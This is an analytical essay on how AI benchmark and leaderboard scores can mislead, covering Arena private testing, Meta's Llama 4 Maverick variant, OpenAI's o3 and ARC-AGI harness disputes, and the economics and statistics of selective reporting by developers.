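Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when close paraphrases are included.

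To test how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the 30% and 70% versions won 42.7% and 49.9%. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

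The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. Arena objected that this gain isn't evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of models correlate closely with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one test will gain as much on the other. The version without Arena data may also have been easy to beat, since its training mix included plenty of mathematics and code and possibly less ordinary conversation.

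Yet the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, and its size on ArenaHard is far larger than luck in choosing a variant could produce. If human voters had shown the same change in win rate, it would have equaled about 200 rating points. A small fraction of that would exceed the 11 to 14 points at issue in the argument over simulations. New votes would not remove this advantage, because the model really would answer the typical Arena prompt better.

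Arena's operators replied that if pre-release testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", according to The Decoder. This is reasonable as long as Arena's visitors have similar preferences to the model's eventual users. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, noting that in one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

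### How quickly new votes remove the error

New votes shrink the part of the error that comes from luck, though more slowly than Arena's phrase "quickly goes to zero" suggests. If a developer chose a variant using 3,000 votes and Arena then collects 2,000 more, the old votes still make up 60% of the total, so about 60% of the original error remains. An excess of 12 points falls to 7.2, and one of 4.5 falls to 2.7. Reducing the 12-point excess to one point would take 33,000 new votes.

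Arena could remove this error immediately by discarding the votes from before the release, but this would make the rating less precise. A rating based on 2,000 votes has a standard error of 7.8 points, compared with 4.9 for one based on 5,000. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one case of a restarted count, in July 2026, when Arena recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only the votes since July 1. The log gives no reason and doesn't connect the change with private testing, but it shows that Arena can discard earlier votes.

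Early votes can also differ from later ones for reasons other than luck. In May 2026, two weeks after listing OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2, Arena updated the model's rating and said the new one reflected the site's full user base. The earlier votes presumably came from only some users.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

In its 2025 reply, Arena announced several changes. Its policy of April 2026 keeps most of them, but with one important number missing:

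| Subject | Arena's plan in 2025 | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | State openly that every developer may test them | States this, within the limits of the system's capacity |
| Retired models | Mark them clearly | Public list of models no longer in battles |
| Scores that get a warning label | Those of developers that tested more than ten models in parallel | Those of all models tested anonymously and later released |
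| When the label comes off | After 2,000 new votes | After "enough fresh votes" |
| Number of variants tested | No commitment | No requirement to publish it |

Arena's warning label has become broader and vaguer. Under the original plan, a developer could have tested ten variants without receiving the label, even though ten identical variants are enough to produce an expected error of nine or ten points. Arena dropped that threshold when it introduced the "preliminary" label in September 2025. But it also dropped the requirement of 2,000 new votes before the label is removed, so readers no longer know how much new evidence supports a rating after its label is gone. Even 2,000 new votes can leave more than half of the error in place.

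Under the 2026 policy, a rating needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to count as stable. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high. A developer can end Arena's test of an unreleased model at any time, but can't stop the test of a public model once it has started, and Arena will publish the public model's result.

A newer option lets a developer put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release. The developer must announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks and confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one the public will get. Arena added no condition about how many other variants the developer tried first.

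Arena's rules on sharing data have become less specific. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, committed LMArena to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1 of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. It also limited the sample a developer would receive after a private test to 20% of the votes. The 2026 policy commits Arena to releasing "a fraction of the data" and to sharing conversations with developers, without a stated limit, to help them improve unreleased models. Arena may still be publishing more than the policy requires. But the policy doesn't require it to publish the number of pre-release votes or the number of variants, and outsiders need both to estimate how much luck affected a preliminary score.

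## Do the tested model and setup match what users get?

Arena's defence of private testing assumes that the developer releases the variant that voters liked. In April 2025 Meta released a different one.

### Llama 4 Maverick, second and thirty-second

Meta launched two Llama 4 models that month and advertised the stronger one, Maverick, with an Arena rating of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the launch statement, which Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, credited that rating to "an experimental chat version" of the model. The phrase was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported the rank as Maverick's own, then added a correction when he realised that Meta had not released the ranked model.

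Others noticed because the public Maverick behaved so differently from the one on Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert called the advertised results fake and criticised Meta for not releasing the model that earned them.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. Arena promised to tighten its rules and added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

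The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because ratings on the leaderboard are often close together. Formatting explains some of the gap. Arena's optional style control, a statistical adjustment meant to remove the influence of length and layout on votes, lowered the experimental version from second to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked or the experimental version's answers were also better in substance. More votes would not have solved the problem, because the original rating, even if accurate, was for a model that nobody could download.

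Meta denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," Al-Dahle wrote. He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly, since Meta had released them as soon as they were ready. Technical problems do affect scores. Artificial Analysis raised the smaller model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on its index, and Maverick from 49 to 50, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". But such problems can't explain the Arena result, because Meta had attributed it to a separate version in its announcement.

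In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" for the launch. Some later retellings leave out "a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his account, the team used different models for different benchmarks. It adds that they did so to game the numbers, but it doesn't put those words in quotation marks, so they may be the outlet's own.

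If LeCun is right, the substitution went beyond Arena. He held a senior post but did not work on the model, so his account is probably what he heard from colleagues. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* quotes him as saying that he had no involvement in any Llama beyond a very indirect part in the first and a push to release the second openly. He was also leaving on poor terms to start his own company.

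Scores on the science test GPQA allow a partial check. Meta reported 69.8% for Maverick, and Epoch AI measured 67% for the released model, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If Meta used a special variant for GPQA, it probably gained little. Seven developers in Epoch's comparison reported their own GPQA scores. Six of those scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is about one point. This difference could be chance, or developers may be slightly better at running their own models, but it is tiny compared with the gap on Arena.

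### o3 before and after its release

A model can also change between its announcement and its release without anyone hiding it. In December 2024, OpenAI invited the nonprofit ARC Prize to present results for OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computing power.

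At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the system with six attempts per task for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. The system produced 33.5 million tokens (pieces of text) in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger, or roughly 56,000 per attempt in both. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, and it added about 12 points to the score.

Nobody knew what this would cost a customer, because OpenAI had not set a price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated $200 and $20,000 per task. ARC Prize later recalculated using the price of a related model, o3-pro, and got $26 and $4,560. The difference matters because ARC Prize's public leaderboard then limited each run to $10,000. The smaller run was well within that limit at $26 a task, but would have cost $20,000 at $200 a task. ARC Prize has since argued that every benchmark score should be reported with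 its cost, since a developer can raise accuracy by spending more.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the December model that ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the released model could take images as input, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the December model on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released model directly on them. Developers are free to use those tasks, which did not include the 100 test tasks. However, ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

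In the retest, the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still well below the 75.7% from December.

At the high setting, o3's score depends heavily on how missing answers are counted. The model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, but counting the unanswered tasks as failures would lower its score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept both numbers off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easy tasks first, so the 37 were not a random sample.

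The December announcement was reasonably open about what had been tested. ARC Prize published the number of attempts and the estimated cost beside the scores, and it published the retest within days of the release. The name caused the confusion. OpenAI sold a model called o3 four months after the public heard that o3 matched people on these puzzles, and customers had to read ARC Prize's follow-up to learn that it was not the model tested in December. The 23-point drop at the medium setting also reflects both a different model and less computing, so it does not measure the effect of either alone.

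### A harness that forgets

The two effects can be separated in a 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI changed the setup but not the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan a sequence of actions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players, so wandering aimlessly lowers the score.

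ARC Prize ran every model through the same simple harness and excluded software built for the games from its official leaderboard. Its tests with Duke University, described by The Decoder, support this policy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score apparently reflected mostly the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

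GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the leaderboard, which surprised its developer, OpenAI, because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves too.

Suppose the model infers on move 12 that a red tile opens a door elsewhere. On move 13, its input includes a record that it stepped on the tile, and perhaps a short note about the move, but not its reasoning about why the tile mattered. It has to infer the rule again, and may instead try something it has already ruled out.

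OpenAI ran the games again with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings its customers can also use. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure.

OpenAI measured this score itself on public games, so it was weaker evidence than a leaderboard result. OpenAI also enlarged the model's memory slightly by setting the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. It considers the two limits nearly equivalent here because most of the text is grids, which its system splits into about one token per character. Such a small change seems unlikely to have tripled the score.

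The new result soon appeared in a headline as a victory over Claude Opus 5, which held the leaderboard record with 30.2%. That comparison was poor because Sol was tested with the new settings and on a different set of games. The official comparison may have been unfair too. According to The Decoder, the question was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Chollet, who accepts such general settings, said ARC Prize had long discussed with OpenAI how to test its models, especially with compaction. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings.

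### 62.7% or 99.9%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games in two harnesses and published both results. In the standard harness, which is used to compare models, Astra received everything it needed to solve a game but had to decide what to write down in visible notes and carry forward. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage under these conditions. The "provider adapter" harness, which shows what a model can do with its own features, let Astra use retained reasoning and compaction.

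ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost) | Provider adapter (cost) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
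| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Above the lowest setting, more effort helped a lot in the standard harness, presumably because the model had to work out so much again after each move. With the adapter, more effort made almost no difference.

The adapter also cost less at every level, because Astra did not have to repeat its work. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster. In the o3 case, by contrast, OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing to get a higher score.

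OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score near the top and repeats it in a table, beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, which OpenAI describes as closer to real-world use and not aimed at this benchmark. The footnote doesn't mention that the other two scores came from the standard harness. The page also quotes ARC Prize's president saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't mention that this result came from the same setup as the 99.9%.

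TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread through the press. The technology news site admits that it also printed the two numbers without the caveat. In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gain of 55 points. There is less evidence on how Sol would have done with the adapter. A commenter called intenex quoted the launch post as putting that score at around 30%, roughly what OpenAI's July experiment would suggest. That would make the gain about 70 points. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the 92 points implied by the published comparison.

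The choice of effort level also raised the score slightly. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any level, and 99.9% was the best of six scores that averaged 98.3%. TNW reports that the draft sent to journalists under embargo had 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. OpenAI probably replaced it with the higher result from a lower setting. The higher result added 1.3 points, compared with 37 from the choice of harness.

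A matched comparison is harder to find for Opus 5. TNW mentions that the model cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, so it can clearly score higher than 30.2%. But Nvidia built that harness to beat the games, so the result doesn't show how the model would score with Anthropic's ordinary memory features.

### What prompts, interfaces and hosts do to a score

Forgetting is especially damaging in a game the player must learn while playing, so few benchmarks will be this sensitive. Epoch AI examined more ordinary choices and found that four widely used programs for running GPQA all word the instructions differently and do not all use the same default temperature, the setting for how random a model's answers are. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch could not show that the settings caused this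 range, because the test has only 198 questions and scores varied about as much when it repeated the same setup.

That is reassuring about prompts, at least for modern reasoning models on simple tests, but less so about selective reporting, since a developer could also try many prompts and publish only the best score.

The harness matters far more in tests where the model has to carry out a job. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix 500 real software problems in the programs' code. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Many of the leads that companies advertise are smaller than that. Epoch found that the effect was strongest in weaker models, which suggests that a good harness makes up for some of what the model lacks.

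Scores can also depend on the interface a tester uses to reach the model. OpenAI reports that its newer interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%, and the Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, where a model deals with simulated customers. Both companies have a reason to promote their own interfaces, but a tester who ignores their advice may well underestimate their models.

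Many companies host the same open model on their own servers, and its score can also depend on the host. In Epoch's GPQA results, charted in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, while others returned empty or shortened answers. In one case, the reasoning setting for gpt-oss never reached the host, so the model performed alike at all three levels.

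Epoch counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for its published scores. The chart therefore shows what a careless tester would report, or how often a customer would go without a correct answer, rather than how well GLM-4.6 itself can answer the questions. Epoch also found that hosts had more trouble with newer models, which lends some support to what Al-Dahle said about Llama 4 in the days after its launch. It also makes outside scores for open models least reliable soon after release, when people most want them.

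Developers can also have technical trouble. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solves 70% of the 477 has solved 334. Its score on all 500 would be about 67% if it failed every missing problem and about 71% if it solved them all. The omission could therefore have raised such a model's score by about three points at most. That is too little to change the overall assessment of a model, but enough to reverse a close ranking against a rival that attempted all 500.

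### When a developer's own setup is fair

OpenAI thinks a model should be tested the way its developer runs it. That view is convincing for the memory settings, because they are part of OpenAI's ordinary products and ARC Prize confirmed their effect on games that OpenAI had not seen. The people who set the human baseline also kept their memories from one move to the next, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts does not test it under the same conditions.

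Critics object that the adapter gives OpenAI an advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use it, while TNW points out that it relies on documented features that any programmer can switch on. Both points are true, because any customer can use the features with OpenAI's models, but Anthropic can't use them with Claude. Testing with the adapter can still be fair if testers let Claude use Anthropic's equivalent features and compare the two results. The launch table didn't include that comparison, which is a fault in the table more than in the adapter. ARC Prize's current policy is to label the two kinds of result and report them separately.

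Even with better labels, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's servers preserve between moves when the adapter is used, so it has to trust the developer for part of the test. With the standard harness, it can read every note the model carries forward.

Tools raise a different issue from memory. ARC Prize also tried Astra in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. Astra wrote a maze solver and later added code to deal with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code. That distinction wouldn't matter to a business that wants a program to solve mazes.

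A single instruction can be harder to judge than a whole harness. Anthropic had reported its FrontierCode scores without the instruction that reduced stray edits. On the same benchmark, OpenAI told Astra to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup. OpenAI disclosed this, saying that the text resembled part of Codex's standard instructions and that it had not tuned the wording for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the longer version of the benchmark, against 63.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's score fairly describes what Codex users get. But the 0.9-point lead is very weak evidence that Astra is the better programmer, because OpenAI had instructed its model to avoid stray edits and Anthropic had not.

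OpenAI has itself used a neutral harness to compare models. In a test of whether models cause unintended harm while operating a computer, it gave its models and Anthropic's the same generic harness "for a fair comparison", without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 22.0% in this setup and 4.3% with one of the product's protections switched on. OpenAI published both numbers under separate labels, and it could have done the same in the ARC-AGI-3 row.

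The argument from real-world use fails for setups that no customer can buy. One example is the December version of o3, with its 1,024 attempts per task. Fortune found another after the Astra launch by comparing archived copies of the announcement. TNW reports that OpenAI had raised Sol's score on a recent set of software vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that Sol's customers don't have. Such a score can still help someone judge what a model could do in the hands of its developer or a thief, but someone choosing a subscription needs the score for the setup they would get.

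Even the ordinary rows of a launch table may not describe the product people know best. OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because it has different instructions and tools. The table's figures for Sol are for the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT's work mode, but people who used ordinary chat in ChatGPT got a slightly different version.

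## Do developers publish only the benchmarks that favour them?

A developer can also mislead readers by leaving out the tests on which its model did badly. Omission is harder to catch than substituting another variant, because outsiders have no published score to check.

### What a good score brings and what exposure costs

Companies publish evaluation results largely because the results help them sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey of what AI companies disclose, notes that good results make a product look more capable than its competitors, and that investors, journalists and the public rely on them to decide which models are most useful. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists downloads, citations and the trust of institutions as further rewards. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025)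 mentions reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. None of the three papers estimates how many customers an extra five points would bring, so the size of the incentive is unknown.

Exposure harms a company more for some practices than for others. Meta's use of a different variant on Arena drew public accusations of fakery. A company that leaves out a weak result has made no false statement. If an outsider later publishes the missing score, the company can reply that the test was flawed or too easy, or that it never ran the test, and by then the launch coverage is over. Wohnig and colleagues observe that selective reporting often falls within the field's current norms, which further reduces the harm to the company.

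Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' own reporting was sparse and in some areas declining, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Their interviews with developers suggested that companies gave low priority to disclosing things only they could know, such as costs and the origin of their data, unless disclosure helped with product adoption or legal compliance. This is evidence that developers choose what to report based on its commercial use, but it is weaker evidence of concealment, because a company that doesn't care about a subject may never have measured it.

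### What readers can infer from silence

Economists studied selective disclosure long before AI benchmarks. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that if buyers know a seller has information about a product, the seller will usually reveal it even when it is unfavourable.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers know every developer has run the test. If none published, readers would assume the average score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent developers had less than 50, and would assume 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would then publish too, lowering the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. The argument holds only if developers can't lie about their scores, publishing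 has no drawbacks of its own, and readers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Ronald Dye changed one assumption in 1985, so that the seller may have no information and can't prove that it has none. A developer that publishes no score may then never have run the test, so readers can't assume the worst, and they can't tell a developer withholding a low score from one that has no score.

Let p be the share of developers that readers think ran the test, and assume that they are right. Let t be the score below which a developer prefers silence. The silent group contains the developers without a score, whose models would have averaged 50, and those that scored below t, whose average is t/2. A developer with a score of exactly t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average that readers expect from the silent group:

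t = [(1 − p) · 50 + p · (t/100) · (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 · √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), which gives these results:

| Share of developers that ran the test | Scores they withhold | Average published score | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50 | None |
| 90% | Below 24 | 62 | 68% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 71 | 29% |
| 10% | Below 49 | 74 | 5% |

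The true average is 50 in every row, so averaging only the published scores overestimates the field by 12 points in the second row and 21 in the third. Readers who take missing scores into account are right on average, but can be wrong about individual developers. In the third row, they assume a score of 41 both for a developer that scored 5 and hid it and for one that never ran the test but would have scored 90. Hiding a low score is even easier when readers draw no conclusion from its absence, because they assume it is 50 and every developer that scored below 50 then prefers not to publish.

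Launch tables fit Dye's version better than the original, because developers don't publish a list of the tests they ran. But p varies a lot between benchmarks. If a coding test has been in every rival's table for a year, readers can be nearly certain that a large developer ran it. They can be much less sure about a test that came out last month or one that only a few specialists use.

Cost is a plausible reason for a small team to skip a test, but rarely for a large company. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks, or roughly $500 for each model and test. That could deter a university group, but it is trivial for a company about to launch a model.

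Developers also have a reason to omit good scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the leading models all score too high for the test to separate them. A developer may drop such a test even if its model scores 98%, so readers cannot assume that a missing score is low. This makes it easier to hide a bad score on an ageing benchmark.

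### Who reports which scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest count of who publishes which benchmark results. It covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which form 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score.

The single party can be an outside leaderboard, and apparently it usually is, so this figure doesn't count unchecked claims by developers. Developers were most often the only source for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps, but the share was only 15.1%, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The collection also draws heavily on leaderboards and public testing software, so it isn't a sample of the score tables developers publish at launch. Still, it is rarely possible to compare two parties'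 scores for the same model and test, since only about 900 of the pairs allow it.

*Evaluation Cards* examined 180 pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, and checked whether the reports included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Outside reports gave only 16.6% of this information on average, and developers gave 0.0%. The zero is partly due to the narrow list of settings, because a developer that explains its prompts, tools and number of runs at length gets no credit for this if it leaves out the temperature.

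Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party. In a narrower set of 181 groups of results, each from several organisations on the same metric, the difference exceeded the threshold in 94 (51.9%). But the threshold doesn't allow for chance differences between runs, and a gap doesn't show whose score was higher.

Two outside evaluators can also get different scores for the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes the database that supplied many of these results, includes a rerun of three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests. No developer had a stake in the original results or the rerun. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low but nonzero scores. On a test of factual knowledge,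 the two runs gave identical scores for about 92% of the items, and random variation in the answers could explain the differences on the rest.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) compares first-party and outside scores more directly. The paper introduces a set of diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. To check its own software, the team reran four similar models from other developers and compared 18 scores with the published ones. The median difference, whether up or down, was about two points. Of the 12 scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and two sets of Python problems, eight were lower than the developer had reported, three were higher and one was the same.

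The average of those 12 scores fell by two points, and more than half of that came from one model's 13-point drop on a Python test. The team attributes that drop to differences in how the two programs generated or processed the answers. The team also had its own model to promote, and it used one fixed setting for every model instead of the one each developer recommends, so somewhat lower scores were to be expected. Like Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA, this one suggests that published scores are roughly accurate, but it can't show whether developers left any out.

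Rivals' scores in a launch table are often less carefully matched to the developer's own. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight reran the competing models under a single setup. Türkoğlu also counted 73 claims that part of a model's design or training was new, 34 of which came with no test of whether the new part helped. As with Dye's problem, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. The counts could be off by a few because language models did most of the classifying, though a program checked that their quotations were real.

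### Are models stronger on the benchmarks that labs report?

Ho and colleagues tried to detect selective reporting statistically. Three of them work for Epoch AI and two for Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. They assume that every model m has a single overall capability, C, and that every benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

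The fit is good, but its typical error is about ten percentage points, partly from noise and partly because models specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

Such differences let a developer make its model look better by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a team runs 30 benchmarks, and its model's scores vary around those predicted from its general level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. If the team publishes only the 12 scores that are highest relative to the predictions, those will average about nine points above prediction. The other 18 will average about six points below.

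To test whether labs report scores selectively, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks created in 2024 or later. At least one of eight leading labs had published a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, while the researchers found no such score for the ten in the second. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group, adding one benchmark to both as an anchor to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different anchors.

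On average, the models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that labs had reported. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about two and a half months of progress. It is still large compared with the differences between competing models. In the same study, for example, GPT-5 is only 0.14 units ahead of OpenAI's earlier o3.

Chance could easily have produced the gap. Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and checked how often the random groups differed as much as the real ones. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that they had no significant evidence of labs optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

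That conclusion is correct as worded, but the test had little power. If the gaps between random groups follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. By this rough calculation, the true gap would have to be 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The test would usually miss a true gap of 0.12 units. The null result is evidence against a gap worth a full year of progress, but it is consistent with anything from no gap to one worth about half a year.

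The comparison can show a boost from training for the reported benchmarks only if some models have it and others lack it. If every lab trained for those benchmarks and every model gained equally, the scores would look the same as if the benchmarks were easier, because adding a fixed amount to every C has the same effect as subtracting it from every D. The fit would lower the difficulties and show no gap.

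The bigger problem is that the study's way of sorting benchmarks can hide the selective omission that Dye's theory predicts. The study counts a benchmark as reported if any of the eight labs published a score on it for any model. Suppose one developer leaves a coding test out of its launch table because its model did badly, and another publishes its score on the same test because its model did well. The test is then counted as reported for both developers, and the data don't show that the first one left it out.

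A better test would examine each launch separately. Researchers could use outside testers' scores to compare a model's results on the benchmarks in its launch table with its results on those the developer left out, after adjusting for difficulty. They would have to exclude saturated benchmarks, which a developer may omit because the model scores near 100%, and check that the other omitted tests existed early enough for the developer to run them. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so much of the work is already done.

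### Detail missing from the tests that developers do report

The Transparency Index graded 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclosed. All but the image company Midjourney published evaluations of their main model's capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much of the test material overlapped with its training data. Only four of the 13 had tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release.

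Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between 12 and four to incentives, since capability results help sell a product, while risk results could increase a company's legal liability. The pattern fits selective disclosure well, but it could also arise if companies never ran the risk tests, which are often harder to design and have fewer accepted standards.

The average grade fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues changed the test. They replaced 55 of the 100 questions, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added companies that hadn't been graded before, including xAI, which got 14 points. IBM got 95, so a company can disclose nearly all of this information, although IBM has less to lose from revealing its methods than companies developing the leading models.

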